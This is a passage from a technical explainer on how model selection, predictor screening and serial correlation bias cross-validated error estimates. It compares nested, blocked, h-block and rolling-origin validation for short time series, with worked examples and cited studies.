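Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found smaller effects on 13 benchmark data sets with hundreds or thousands of cases. They tuned only two settings of a classifier, either once on all the data or separately within each of ten folds. Tuning on all the data gave a lower error estimate every time, with a median difference of 0.2 percentage points. The largest difference was 1.2 points, for breast cancer data, where the estimated error was 26.3 instead of 27.5 per cent.

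A long search can also lead to a worse model. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with one width setting for all predictors to a version with a separate setting for each. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with ideal settings it could not do worse. But on heart disease data with 170 training cases and 13 predictors, the second version had a better leave-one-out score and yet a higher error on new cases, 22.8 per cent against 16.7. The search had mostly fitted the extra settings to noise in the leave-one-out score.

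The optimism also differs between methods. Cawley and Talbot examined a common shortcut in which researchers tune a method on the first five of many random divisions and then use the median settings for all of them. On the heart data, this lowered the reported error by 1.0 point for one method and 0.3 for another. A comparison based on such scores can therefore favour the method whose tuning is least reliable.

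### Screening predictors before making the folds

A forecaster with 40 years of rainfall data and 200 possible predictors might keep the few that correlate best with rainfall over all 40 years and then cross-validate a regression on them. Climate scientists call selecting predictors this way screening. Screening on all the data, including the held-out years, biases the estimate for every model that uses the selected predictors, whereas picking the best of several models makes only the estimate for the chosen model misleading.

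*Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction* (DelSole, 2010), a lecture on climate forecasting, demonstrates this with 200 random series and India's summer monsoon rainfall. The best of the random series had a correlation of 0.38 with rainfall, and leave-one-out cross-validation on 57 years failed to show that it was useless. The series explains 14 per cent of the variance in the full sample, and if all years have about the same leverage, its cross-validated skill, measured against the training mean, is still 0.11. Leaving out one year barely changes the regression line, and the other 56 years still contain the coincidence that got the series selected.

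Such coincidences are easy to find. With 20 unrelated predictors, the chance that at least one passes a 5 per cent significance test is 64 per cent. Gilbert Walker, who studied the monsoon statistically, published the formula for this calculation in 1914. Modern forecasters can search thousands of series from around the world. Many are nearly identical, but DelSole estimated that the maps of seven weather variables for a single month still contain the equivalent of about 500 independent series.

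Another of DelSole's examples used real predictors. He mapped the correlation between monsoon rainfall and earlier sea surface temperatures for 1950 to 1989, and turned two such maps into predictors. Together they explained 74 per cent of the variance in rainfall, and the regression also did well in cross-validation. For the years 1990 to 2006, which he had kept out of the whole analysis, the correlation between forecast and observed rainfall was -0.12.

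DelSole then compared the predictors behind the Indian Meteorological Department's 2006 forecast with the six of 200 random series that best matched past rainfall. He concluded that, once screening was taken into account, the apparent skill of some operational forecasts was consistent with no skill. In the lecture, he also cited Klotzbach and Gray's hurricane forecasts as an example of screening. DelSole and Shukla had made the same argument in the *Journal of Climate* in 2009, about forecasts of the monsoon and the number of Atlantic hurricanes. The forecasts' cross-validated scores were therefore not evidence of skill, although the forecasts may still have been useful, since a predictor found by screening can have a real effect.

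Tippett describes a more elaborate case from seasonal forecasting. The forecasters started with 40 runs of a climate model and kept those that had matched past observations well. They then extracted the main patterns from these runs and kept only the patterns with skill. The cross-validated correlation was 0.84. When Tippett applied the same procedure to random numbers 1,000 times, the correlation averaged 0.8.

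In a 1987 study of North Pacific sea surface temperature forecasts, Michaelsen measured the gap between a model's skill on the data used to build it and its cross-validated skill. The gap grew with each decision based on the data, whether that was selecting a predictor or estimating a coefficient.

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested which decisions bias the estimate most. They generated 50 random predictors for samples of 20 to 1,000 cases, selected some of the predictors, tuned a classifier and estimated its accuracy. Because the predictors were random, the estimate should have been 50 per cent. When they did all the selection and tuning on the full data before estimating accuracy, the estimates were far too high in small samples and still noticeably too high with 1,000 cases.

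Vabalas and colleagues then moved just one of the two steps inside the folds at a time. When they selected predictors outside the folds and tuned inside, accuracy was significantly above 50 per cent at every sample size. When they tuned outside and selected predictors inside, accuracy was significantly too high at 56 per cent of the sample sizes for a support vector machine, but at only 2 per cent for logistic regression. Selecting predictors outside the folds was therefore the more serious fault here, although they note that tuning could matter more for models that rely less on selecting predictors.

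They also surveyed 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. Smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy, with a correlation of -0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. Faulty validation is a plausible cause, but journals may also be less likely to publish small studies with poor results, which would produce the same pattern.

### Nested cross-validation

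Nested cross-validation uses an inner loop to choose the model and an outer loop to measure the error of the whole procedure, including the choice. Cawley and Talbot trace the idea to a 1974 paper by Stone, who called it a "double cross". Bates and colleagues use a different procedure, also called nested cross-validation, to calculate confidence intervals. The steps for 40 observations, with five folds in each loop, are as follows:

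1. Divide the 40 observations into five outer folds of eight and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the other 32 into five inner folds of six or seven.
3. Cross-validate every candidate model on the inner folds, repeating any screening of predictors within each inner training set of 25 or 26 observations.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest inner error estimate and fit it to all 32 observations, again including the screening.
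5. Predict the eight observations set aside in step 1 and record the losses.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for the other outer folds. The average of the 40 losses is the error estimate.
7. To get a model for forecasting, run ordinary five-fold cross-validation on all 40 observations, choose the best candidate and fit it to all 40.

The table counts the fits needed to compare 20 candidates.

| Purpose | Observations fitted | Observations tested | Number of fits |
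|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing within the outer folds | 25 or 26 | 6 or 7 | 500 |
| Measuring the error | 32 | 8 | 5 |
| Choosing the final model | 32 | 8 | 100 |
| Fitting the final model | 40 | None | 1 |

At one second per fit, the 606 fits take about ten minutes. The selected candidate may differ between outer folds, but the forecaster does not have to pick between them, because the final model is chosen in step 7. If every outer fold leads to a different model, the data are probably too few to support the choice.

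Every step that uses the outcome belongs inside the folds. This includes screening, tuning and less obvious decisions such as when to stop training a neural network. *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS* (2026) chooses the stopping point separately within each of five outer folds, for a network with about 50,000 adjustable parameters and only 364 cases. Tippett gives the example of forecasters who summarise rainfall over a region by its main patterns and then try to predict those patterns. They have to calculate the patterns without the held-out years, because rainfall is the outcome.

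Nesting greatly reduced the bias in experiments with random data. In Vabalas and colleagues' simulations, nested estimates were close to 50 per cent whatever the sample size. Varma and Simon used leave-one-out as the outer loop. For shrunken centroids, their error estimate averaged 54.2 per cent, against a true rate of 50. For a support vector machine and data with some real differences between the categories, the nested estimate averaged 35.3 per cent and the true rate 32.0.

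Varma and Simon attribute the remaining excess to the training sets, which had 39 cases instead of 40. This cannot explain the excess in the random data, where the error rate is 50 per cent for a training set of any size. A more likely cause is the negative correlation between held-out and training averages, which also produces negative skill in climate forecasts.

Nested cross-validation can repeat only the decisions that the forecaster has written down as rules, which leaves out any choices made earlier by plotting all the data, trying several models and dropping the poor ones. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) guards against the effect of such choices by using nested cross-validation on 2,121 people and keeping another 2,121 for a single run after all decisions are final. A forecaster with 40 observations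 can't set aside half of them, so the only comparable check may be to wait for new data.

### Does nesting leave too few data for the choice?

The main objection to nesting is that the inner loop compares models fitted to very small training sets. In the example above, the models are fitted to 25 or 26 observations in the inner loop and to 32 in the final choice. The inner loop may therefore select simpler models than the final choice does.

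The earlier regression with five predictors that account for a fifth of the variance shows how this can happen. Its expected error is lower than that of the plain mean only when it is fitted to more than 27 observations. On average, therefore, the mean does better in the inner loop, where models are fitted to 25 or 26 observations, and the regression does better in the final choice, where they are fitted to 32. If each choice followed these averages, the outer loop would measure the error of the mean fitted to 32 observations, which is 1.29σ². The final model would be a regression fitted to 40 observations, with an expected error of 1.18σ², so the estimate would be about 9 per cent too high.

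More inner folds reduce the problem. With ten, the inner models are fitted to 28 or 29 observations, enough to favour the regression. The number of fits rises from 606 to 1,206 if the final choice also uses ten folds. Leave-one-out would raise the inner training size to 31, but Mason and Tippett (2004) warn in *Cross-validation for selection of statistical models* that it tends to choose too many predictors, even with long records. Ten inner folds therefore seem a reasonable compromise.

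A second objection is that nested estimates vary more, as Baygin and colleagues and *RobustModelMaker* (2026) point out. But the winner's ordinary estimate varies less partly because it is always the lowest of the set, and it is biased. For 20 equally good models with independent estimates, the winner's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.5d but a root mean squared error of 1.9d. A nested estimate would have a root mean squared error of roughly d, ignoring the effect of smaller training sets.

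The advantage shrinks when the candidates are few and similar. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the root mean squared error of the winner's estimate is 1.13d with 20 candidates and 1.04d with five. A forecaster who compares five similar models, all specified in advance, therefore loses little by skipping the outer loop. This does not apply if the forecaster has also screened the predictors, because the bias from screening can be much larger.

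Reducing the number of choices helps with or without nested cross-validation. Going from 20 independent candidates to three lowers the average shortfall from 1.87d to 0.85d. DelSole suggests fixing the number of predictors in advance at about a tenth of the number of independent observations, so 40 observations would allow four predictors. He also suggests choosing predictors on physical grounds, or keeping all of them in a method such as ridge regression. For very small data sets, Cawley and Talbot prefer to avoid selection and average over the possible settings in a Bayesian analysis. They also mention random forests as a way to avoid selection.

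Other methods correct the chosen model's error estimate directly. Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix replace it with a weighted mean of all the candidates' estimates, which they describe as a smooth version of nested cross-validation. The weighted mean always lies between the lowest and highest of those estimates, whereas a nested estimate from a small sample can fall outside that range. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026), which concerns scores that summarise patients' other illnesses, uses the bootstrap instead. It subtracts one term for the optimism from fitting a single model and another for the optimism from choosing the best of several.

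A weighted mean of the candidates' error estimates avoids the small inner training sets, but its accuracy depends on theirs. If the forecaster screened the predictors on all the data, every estimate may be too low, and the mean would then be too low whatever the weights.

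## When does ordinary k-fold fail on time series, and when is it valid?

Ordinary k-fold cross-validation assigns observations to folds at random, which often makes the error estimate too low for a time series. The estimate can still be accurate if the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time) and the model predicts each value from enough recent values that its errors are uncorrelated. Many economic and climate records do not meet these conditions, or are too short to tell whether they do.

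### What random folds get wrong

Values close together in time tend to be similar, which statisticians call serial correlation. Random folds can then cause three separate problems:

- The training set contains near-copies of the test cases, because the months on either side of a held-out month are usually still in it.
- The model learns from values that come after the one it predicts, which a real forecaster does not have.
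- The process may change, so that the future differs from the past. Random folds test the model only on the same periods that it was fitted to.

A random walk shows how much near-copies and future values affect prediction error. Each value equals the previous one plus an independent random step with mean zero and variance 1. The table gives the error variance of the best prediction for different sets of known values.

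| Known values | Error variance |
|---|---|
| The value four steps earlier | 4 |
| The value one step earlier | 1 |
| The values one step earlier and one step later | 0.5 |

For a random walk whose steps have variance 1, a forecast four steps ahead has an error variance of 4. If the training set includes the value just before the target, the variance falls to 1. If it also includes the value just after, the best prediction is the average of the two neighbours. Its error is half the difference between the steps into and out of the held-out value, so the variance is (1 + 1)/4, or 0.5.

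With random folds, a neighbour is sometimes held out too, so the nearest training value is further away. In a long random walk, the average error variance of the best prediction is 0.54 with ten folds, 0.58 with five and 0.83 with two. Five-fold cross-validation would therefore underestimate the error variance of a one-step forecast by 42 per cent and that of a four-step forecast by 85 per cent.

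This happens with models that can use the date to find a held-out value's neighbours, such as a smooth curve or a decision tree with the date as a predictor. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes the result as a shift from forecasting to filling in missing values. A model that predicts each value to equal the previous one does not have this problem, because its error is a single step of the walk, with variance 1, whichever fold the value is in.

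A changing process can make the estimate too low even without serial correlation in the noise. Suppose an outcome rises by 0.1 a year, with independent noise of variance 1, and a forecaster predicts the mean of the past 30 years. Leave-one-out gives an average error estimate of 1.84, but the expected squared error for next year is 3.44, because the held-out years are spread around the middle of the record and next year is 15.5 years past that middle.

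### Why correlated errors favour models that follow the noise

Serial correlation can also lead cross-validation to choose a bad model. To see why, write each outcome as a predictable part plus an error, yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ. The squared error of the held-out prediction ŷᵢ is then

(yᵢ - ŷᵢ)² = (μᵢ - ŷᵢ)² + εᵢ² + 2εᵢ(μᵢ - ŷᵢ)

If μᵢ is a fixed trend and the errors have mean zero, averaging over data sets gives

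expected held-out loss = expected (μᵢ - ŷᵢ)² + variance of εᵢ - 2 × covariance of ŷᵢ and εᵢ

De Brabanter and colleagues (2011) prove this formula for leave-one-out in *Kernel Regression in the Presence of Correlated Errors*. Its last part, the cross term, is zero when the errors are independent, because the prediction uses only other observations, whose errors are unrelated to εᵢ. When neighbouring errors are positively correlated, a prediction based on the neighbours includes part of εᵢ. The covariance is then positive, which lowers the error estimate, and it is largest for models that follow the neighbouring observations most closely.

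For example, suppose a long series has a constant mean and noise of variance 1, and the correlation between noise terms decays geometrically with the time between them. One model predicts each value as the average of its two neighbours, and the other predicts it as the mean of the whole series. The table compares the neighbour model's average leave-one-out error estimate with its actual error on a new value whose noise is unrelated to that of its neighbours.

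| Correlation of adjacent errors | Estimate, two neighbours | Actual error, two neighbours | Estimate and actual error, overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.63 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 1.78 | 1 |

The overall mean always predicts a new value of this kind better than the neighbours do, but cross-validation selects the neighbours once the correlation exceeds 0.27.

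Hart (1991), in *Kernel Regression Estimation with Time Series Errors*, proved a similar result for kernel smoothers, which estimate a trend by a weighted average of nearby values. The bandwidth sets how far the average reaches. In large samples with sufficiently correlated errors, cross-validation tends to choose a bandwidth so small that the curve passes almost through every point. For one common choice of weights, a correlation of about 0.16 between adjacent errors is enough if the correlation fades geometrically, or about 0.23 if only adjacent errors are correlated. The theorem explained what Hart and Wehrly had found in examples in 1986.

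Hart's simulations used a closely related criterion that also assumes uncorrelated errors. With 300 noisy observations, the ideal bandwidth rose from about 30 observations to 42 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.7, because correlated noise needs more smoothing. The selected bandwidth instead fell from 29 observations to 2.5. A longer record did not solve the problem, since the error relative to the ideal bandwidth was larger with 300 observations than with 100.

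De Brabanter and colleagues found the same pattern when they used cross-validation itself on 200 observations. The chosen bandwidth was 18 observations with independent errors, 7 with a correlation of 0.14 and 1.4 with a correlation of 0.61. They cite earlier observations of such undersmoothing, including Altman (1990). *Nonparametric Regression with Correlated Errors* (Opsomer, Wang and Yang, 2001) reviews how several popular methods of choosing the amount of smoothing fail. Negative correlation leads to too much smoothing instead.

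Whether a small bandwidth is a mistake depends on its purpose. Hart smoothed an index of European wheat prices for 1500 to 1869. Methods that allowed for correlation gave bandwidths of 24 and 37 years, while the criterion that ignored it gave 2.1 years. Hart notes that the rough 2.1-year curve would be useful for estimating missing prices, while the smoother ones describe the slowly varying part of the series. Extending the trend in a forecast requires a smoother curve, but random folds favor the curve that best fills gaps.

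### Turning a series into a table of cases

A model's errors can be uncorrelated even when the series itself is correlated over time. If the model already uses the recent values that matter, the remaining error may be unpredictable noise. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) use this idea in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* to defend ordinary k-fold for autoregressions, which predict a series only from its own past values.

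The forecaster begins by rearranging the series into a table. With two past values as predictors, the six yearly values 12, 15, 11, 14, 13 and 16 give four cases:

| Case | Value two years earlier | Value one year earlier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| 3 | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| 4 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

The forecaster then randomly assigns the cases to folds, keeping each outcome with its own predictors. If case 1 is held out, its outcome, 11, is still in the training data as a predictor in cases 2 and 3. This can look at first like leakage, where information about the test cases reaches the model.

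The defence of k-fold is that this reuse does little harm if the model has enough past values, or lags:

1. Each outcome equals a fixed function of the predictors in its row plus a new error.
2. The errors in different rows are uncorrelated. An unusually low value in one year can affect the next year's value, but the model accounts for that effect through the predictors.
3. The other outcomes therefore reveal little about the error in the held-out row, and the cross term is approximately zero.
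4. The held-out loss then averages approximately the noise variance plus the cost of estimating the model, as it does for independent cases.

The objection to training on data from after the test period is that the relation between past and present values may have changed, so the later data can give the model information that a forecaster could not have had at the time. This objection does not apply to a stationary series, where the relation stays the same and a row from 2015 is as relevant as one from 1995 for learning to predict 2005.

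Ordinary k-fold can still be valid when the model is more general than it needs to be. Bergmeir and colleagues point out that the errors of such a model are also uncorrelated, for example when it uses five lags and only three matter. They say that this is common with machine learning methods, which are so flexible that the main danger is overfitting, which cross-validation can detect. *lassopack* (2019), a paper on software for penalised regression, draws the same conclusion for autoregressions with too many lags, provided that they are not badly wrong in other ways.

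### How well did the method work in simulations?

Bergmeir and colleagues tested the idea on three stationary processes, generating 1,000 series of 200 values from each. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, describe the processes:

- In an autoregression, each value depends on the previous three.
- In a moving-average process, each value depends on the current random shock and the one before it.
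- A seasonal autoregression imitates monthly accidental deaths in the United States.

Cross-validation gave consistently more accurate error estimates than holding out the end of the series, provided that the model was correctly specified.

Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the experiment with five lags, ten folds and a method that combines decision rules with linear regressions. They estimated the error from the first 140 values of each series and measured the true error on the last 60. Cross-validation again generally gave better estimates than a single held-out stretch. Varying the length of the series from 100 to 3,000 values did not noticeably affect the accuracy of the estimates.

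They argue, however, that the original comparison was biased towards cross-validation. Cross-validation averaged the errors from several folds, while the competing method used only one test period, which might have been unusually easy or hard. The comparison also used stationary, mostly artificial series, which leave out the changes that make real forecasting difficult.

Their results for 62 real series support that concern. On the 31 stationary series, ordinary k-fold had the best average rank of 11 methods, but on the 31 non-stationary ones it was among the worst. Across all 62, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error. This is good evidence that stationarity matters, but the series had half-hourly, hourly or daily values, and typically a few thousand of them. A forecaster with 30 annual values has much less information to judge whether a series is stationary.

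### Checking the errors for correlation

Bergmeir and colleagues' condition suggests a practical check. After fitting the model, the forecaster tests whether its residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions, are serially correlated. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, recommends the Ljung-Box test for this. For n residuals, the test statistic is

Q = n(n+2) × [r₁²/(n-1) + r₂²/(n-2) + … + r_h²/(n-h)]

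where r₁ is the correlation between residuals one step apart, r₂ between those two steps apart, and so on up to h steps. A large Q means that the model has left some predictable pattern in the residuals, so it probably needs more lags or other predictors.

In *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, Caceres and Hyndman document an R function that runs cross-validation and this test together. They warn that if the test is significant, the cross-validated error can be too low and the forecaster should not use it.

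A simple underfitted model shows the size of the problem. Suppose a forecaster predicts a stationary series using its mean over 30 years, ignoring the correlation between adjacent years. The series has variance 1, and its autocorrelation decays geometrically as the lag grows.

| Correlation of adjacent years | Average leave-one-out estimate | Actual error, next year | Actual error, distant year |
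|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.26 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is 6 per cent too low for next year and 12 per cent too low for a distant year. With a correlation of 0.8, the figures are 19 and 37 per cent. The mean has only one parameter and gives neighbouring years no extra weight, so the estimate could be considerably further off for a flexible model.

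The test is weak when data are few. With 30 residuals, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, more than twice the 0.16 that can ruin the choice of a kernel smoother in large samples. Testing many lags at once weakens the test further. The R function uses 24 lags by default, for which Q must exceed about 36, but with 30 residuals a correlation of 0.5 between adjacent ones adds only 8 to Q. A forecaster with a short record should therefore test only the first few lags, and should not take a non-significant result as proof that the errors are uncorrelated.

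The case for k-fold has other limits that the residual test does not address. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* restricts it to pure autoregressions, without outside predictors such as prices or sea temperatures. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) warns that ordinary cross-validation fails when a regression is only the best available approximation to a more complicated relation, because training and test samples are then correlated. *Forecasting* adds that many methods process a series one value at a time and have difficulty with values missing from the middle. Random folds create such gaps, so they are hard to use with these methods.

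### Uncorrelated errors do not remove all the bias

Burman and Nolan first argued in 1992 that cross-validation works well if past errors do not help to predict the next one, and this became conventional wisdom. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that this condition does not make the cross term zero in a finite sample, and argues that the defence is therefore incomplete even for a correctly specified autoregression.

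His counterexample is the simplest autoregression, known as AR(1), in which each value depends only on the one before:

yᵢ = ρyᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ

Here ρ is between -1 and 1 but not zero. The forecaster knows the form of the model and only has to estimate ρ. When case i is held out, the least-squares estimate is

slope without case i = (sum of yⱼ₋₁yⱼ over the other cases) / (sum of yⱼ₋₁² over the other cases)

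and the prediction for case i is yᵢ₋₁ times this slope.

The held-out error εᵢ affects this slope even though the fit excludes case i. A large positive error in 2010 raises the value for 2010, which is the predictor for 2011. If ρ is positive, it also raises the values for 2011 and later years. These values enter the slope through the later cases, so the prediction for 2010 depends on the error in 2010, and the covariance between the two need not be zero.

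The last case in the series is an exception, because its error has no later values to affect. The bias would disappear for every case if all the predictors were unrelated to all past and future errors. Lagged outcomes cannot meet that requirement, because the error in one outcome becomes part of a later predictor.

The bias can also differ between models, so cross-validation may choose the wrong one even if every candidate has uncorrelated errors. But under general conditions the bias vanishes as the series grows, because the estimated slope approaches a constant and each error has less influence on it. *Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series* (2017) supports this by proving that, for a class of dependent series, the k-fold estimate approaches the true risk as the series lengthens.

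Lusompa does not measure the size of the bias, so the paper cannot show whether it matters for 30 or 100 observations. The AR(1) formula suggests that it is often small. Replacing yⱼ by ρyⱼ₋₁ + εⱼ splits the slope into its true value and an estimation error:

slope without case i = ρ + (sum of yⱼ₋₁εⱼ over the other cases) / (sum of yⱼ₋₁² over the other cases)

The true value ρ adds nothing to the cross term, because εᵢ averages zero whatever yᵢ₋₁ is. If the denominator of this fraction were fixed, the estimation error would add nothing either, because each product in the cross term would contain both εᵢ and the error εⱼ from another year, and the later of the two averages zero whatever happened before. The bias therefore arises only because the denominator varies with the errors. Unless the series is close to a random walk, this bias should shrink faster than 1/n, while the extra forecast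 error from estimating the slope falls as 1/n.

Lusompa shows that the formula Bergmeir and colleagues used is not exact, but he notes that they assumed it only as an approximation. Their simulations suggest that the approximation is good enough for a well-specified autoregression with a few hundred values. Nobody seems to have shown this for very short or very persistent series. Lusompa suggests that forecasters concerned about the bias use methods that leave out a block of neighbouring observations.

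### Overlapping windows in neural forecasters

Neural networks often forecast from windows, each a short run of past values followed by the value to predict. Two windows with ten daily inputs that start one day apart share nine of those inputs. Cutting the series into windows before splitting it into training and test sets can therefore put values from the test period into the training windows.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how leakage between training and test data affects the error estimate. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that keeps a memory of earlier values as it reads a sequence, on 1,462 daily temperatures from 2013 to 2017. For the "leaky" version, they cut the data into windows before splitting it, and for the "clean" version, they split first and cut windows separately within each part. They repeated the comparison with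 ten folds and with two kinds of sequential split that tested the model on the last fifth of the series.

The table shows the root mean squared error for ten folds, in the units of the temperature data. The horizon is how many days ahead the model forecasts.

| Window | Horizon | Clean | Leaky | Reduction from leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 day | 1.94 | 1.86 | 3.7% |
| 7 days | 1 day | 1.76 | 1.63 | 7.2% |
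| 3 days | 1 day | 1.73 | 1.65 | 4.8% |
| 10 days | 2 days | 2.09 | 1.68 | 19.3% |
| 10 days | 3 days | 2.89 | 2.30 | 20.5% |

Ten-fold cross-validation gave the most distorted error estimates in all five settings. With the sequential splits, cutting the windows too early never reduced the error by more than 5 per cent.

The large figures at longer horizons need some caution. The study used one series and one kind of network. The folds were unbroken stretches of about 146 days, so only about ten windows at each end of a fold would have mixed training and test values. So few windows seem unlikely to lower the error by a fifth. At a two-day horizon, the standard deviation between runs was also 0.47 for the clean results and 0.01 for the leaky ones, so unstable training may explain part of the gap.

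K-fold is still likely to cause more trouble at longer horizons, because forecasts made several steps ahead have correlated errors even when the model is correct. Overlapping predictors in a table of lagged values do little harm if the errors are uncorrelated. In the random walk, however, the errors of successive four-step forecasts share three of their four random steps, so their correlation is 0.75. For two-step forecasts it is 0.5. If the folds are random, a flexible model can match a held-out case to a neighbour that has almost the same predictors and much of the same noise in its outcome. The case for using k-fold with autoregressions is therefore much stronger for one-step forecasts.

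Cutting the windows after the split prevents values from appearing in both the training and test data, but neighbouring values are still dependent, so the first days of a test fold resemble the last days of the training data before it. Cutting this way also discards data. With ten-day windows, each separate stretch loses its first ten outcomes, which is too many to lose in every fold when there are only 40 observations.

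### Several rows from one year or country

Observations can also depend on one another because they belong to the same group, such as those from several weather stations in one year or from one country over several years. Random folds then split the group between the training and test sets.

Suppose a forecaster has five observations from each of many countries. Each outcome is the sum of a country effect with variance 1, which all five observations share, and independent noise with variance 1. If the model's inputs identify the country, the model can predict a held-out observation with the mean of the country's other four. The error variance is then 1.25, with 1 from the noise in the held-out outcome and 0.25 from the noise in the mean. For a country that is not in the data, the forecaster has only the overall mean, and the error variance is about 2.

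The relevant error depends on how the forecaster will use the model. If the model will forecast for new countries, all rows from one country should go into the same fold. *Kernel estimation of bivariate time-varying coefficient model for longitudinal data* (2021) does this with repeated measurements of the same people, to keep the training and validation sets independent. If the model will forecast only for countries already in the data, holding out a whole country would make the error estimate too high. The forecaster still has to respect the order of the years within each country.

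A data set with yearly records from 12 weather stations over 30 years has 360 rows. Each new forecast will be for a year outside the data, so all 12 rows from a year belong in the same fold. If the stations tend to have wet and dry years together, the 360 rows contain little more information about next year than 30 independent observations would.

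## Which way of splitting gives the best error estimate for a short time series?

For a short series that seems stable, blocked cross-validation, whose folds are unbroken stretches of time, is usually the best choice. If the series is changing, fitting the model only to the past and forecasting forwards is usually safer. This forward testing uses fewer of the observations than blocked cross-validation, which uses them all, but it matches the forecaster's real task. In blocked cross-validation, most of the models are fitted using data from after the test period. The large comparisons of these methods used at least 100 observations per series, so the evidence for series of 30 or 40 observations comes partly from calculation.

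### Holding out stretches of time

Blocked cross-validation is ordinary k-fold cross-validation without the shuffle. With 40 observations and five folds, the first fold is observations 1 to 8, the second is 9 to 16, and so on. For each test fold, a model is fitted to the other 32 observations. Only the test cases where two blocks meet have an immediate neighbour in the training data. They make up 20 per cent of all test cases, compared with about 96 per cent when the folds are random.

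A forecaster can separate the training and test sets further by dropping a few observations on each side of the test block. With gaps of three, a model tested on an inner block trains on 26 observations, and one tested on the first or last block trains on 29. If correlation decays geometrically with the distance between observations, these gaps reduce the correlation between a test case and the nearest training case to 0.06 when adjacent observations have a correlation of 0.5, but only to 0.41 when they have a correlation of 0.8. In the second case, getting below 0.05 would take a gap of 13, which would leave six training observations for the model tested on the middle block.

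Gaps remove even more training data when the folds are random, because the test cases are scattered over the whole series. Dropping every training observation within three steps of a test case would leave, on average, about eight of the 40 observations for training. This method, called modified cross-validation, is therefore of little use for short series.

Burman, Chow and Nolan (1994) applied the idea of a gap to leave-one-out. Their h-block method tests on one observation at a time and drops the h observations on each side of it from the training data. With h = 3, most models train on 33 of the 40 observations. Schnaubelt (2019) notes in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* that Racine (2000) found the method inconsistent, meaning that the probability of choosing the correct model does not approach 1 as the series grows.

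Racine's alternative, hv-block, uses a test block of 2v + 1 observations, again with gaps of h, and moves the block forward one observation at a time. With v = 2 and h = 3, a series of 40 observations requires 36 fits, most of them to 29 observations. Racine argued that hv-block is consistent by assuming a balanced design, in which every observation, and every pair of observations, appears equally often in the test blocks. Zheng showed in 2019 that the design is not balanced, so the argument does not establish consistency. In this example, the first observation is in one test block and most others are in five, while observations 1 and 20 are never in the same block. This matters little for a forecaster with 40 observations, since consistency concerns very long series.

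### Testing only on later observations

The simplest forward test is to fit the model to the first part of the series and forecast the rest. With 40 observations, the model can be fitted once to the first 32 and tested on the last eight, but the error estimate then depends on whether those eight were unusual.

Rolling-origin evaluation spreads the test over more dates:

1. Fit the model to observations 1 to 20 and forecast observation 21.
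2. Add observation 21 to the training data, refit the model and forecast observation 22.
3. Continue until the model has forecast observation 40, then average the losses.

This gives 20 one-step forecasts from models fitted to between 20 and 39 observations, or 29.5 on average. Only 17 four-step forecasts are possible, and their errors overlap. A forecaster who thinks old data are misleading can instead use a sliding window, which drops the oldest observation whenever a new one is added.

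Bayesian statisticians call the rolling-origin method leave-future-out cross-validation, and usually score the probability density that the model gave to each outcome. Bayesian models can be slow to fit, so in 2020 Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari proposed updating an earlier fit by reweighting its simulated parameter values, and refitting the model only when the weights become unreliable.

Repeated holdout picks several dates at random, fits the model to a stretch before each date and tests it on a shorter stretch after it. Cerqueira and colleagues use 60 per cent of the series for fitting and the next 10 per cent for testing. With 40 observations, that means fitting on 24 and testing on 4, so there are only 13 possible dates and the samples overlap heavily.

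The table shows how each method uses 40 observations, not counting the final fit to all 40. A model that predicts from past values of the series has slightly fewer cases, because the first few observations lack a full set of predictors.

| Method | Fits | Observations tested | Training observations per fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked, five folds | 5 | 40 | 32 |
| Blocked, five folds, gaps of three | 5 | 40 | 26 or 29 |
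| Random, five folds, gaps of three | 5 | 40 | About 8 |
| h-block, h = 3 | 40 | 40 | 33 to 36 |
| hv-block, h = 3, v = 2 | 36 | 40 | 29 to 32 |
| Last eight observations | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| Rolling-origin from observation 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 to 39 |
| Sliding window of 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Repeated holdout, ten dates | 10 | At most 16 | 24 |

For a regression with five predictors and 40 independent observations, the smaller training sets would bias the error estimate upward by 5 per cent for blocked folds, 10 per cent for blocked folds with gaps and 9 per cent for rolling-origin evaluation.

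### The trade-off in a 30-year record

In the previous section's examples, a forecaster predicts next year's value with the mean of the past 30 years. The table adds the average error estimates from the other methods for the three stationary series, which differ in the correlation between adjacent years, and for the series that rises by 0.1 a year.

| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Rising by 0.1 a year |
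|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.84 |
| Blocked, five folds | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 2.20 |
| Blocked, five folds, gaps of three | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 2.57 |
| Rolling-origin from year 15 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 2.42 |
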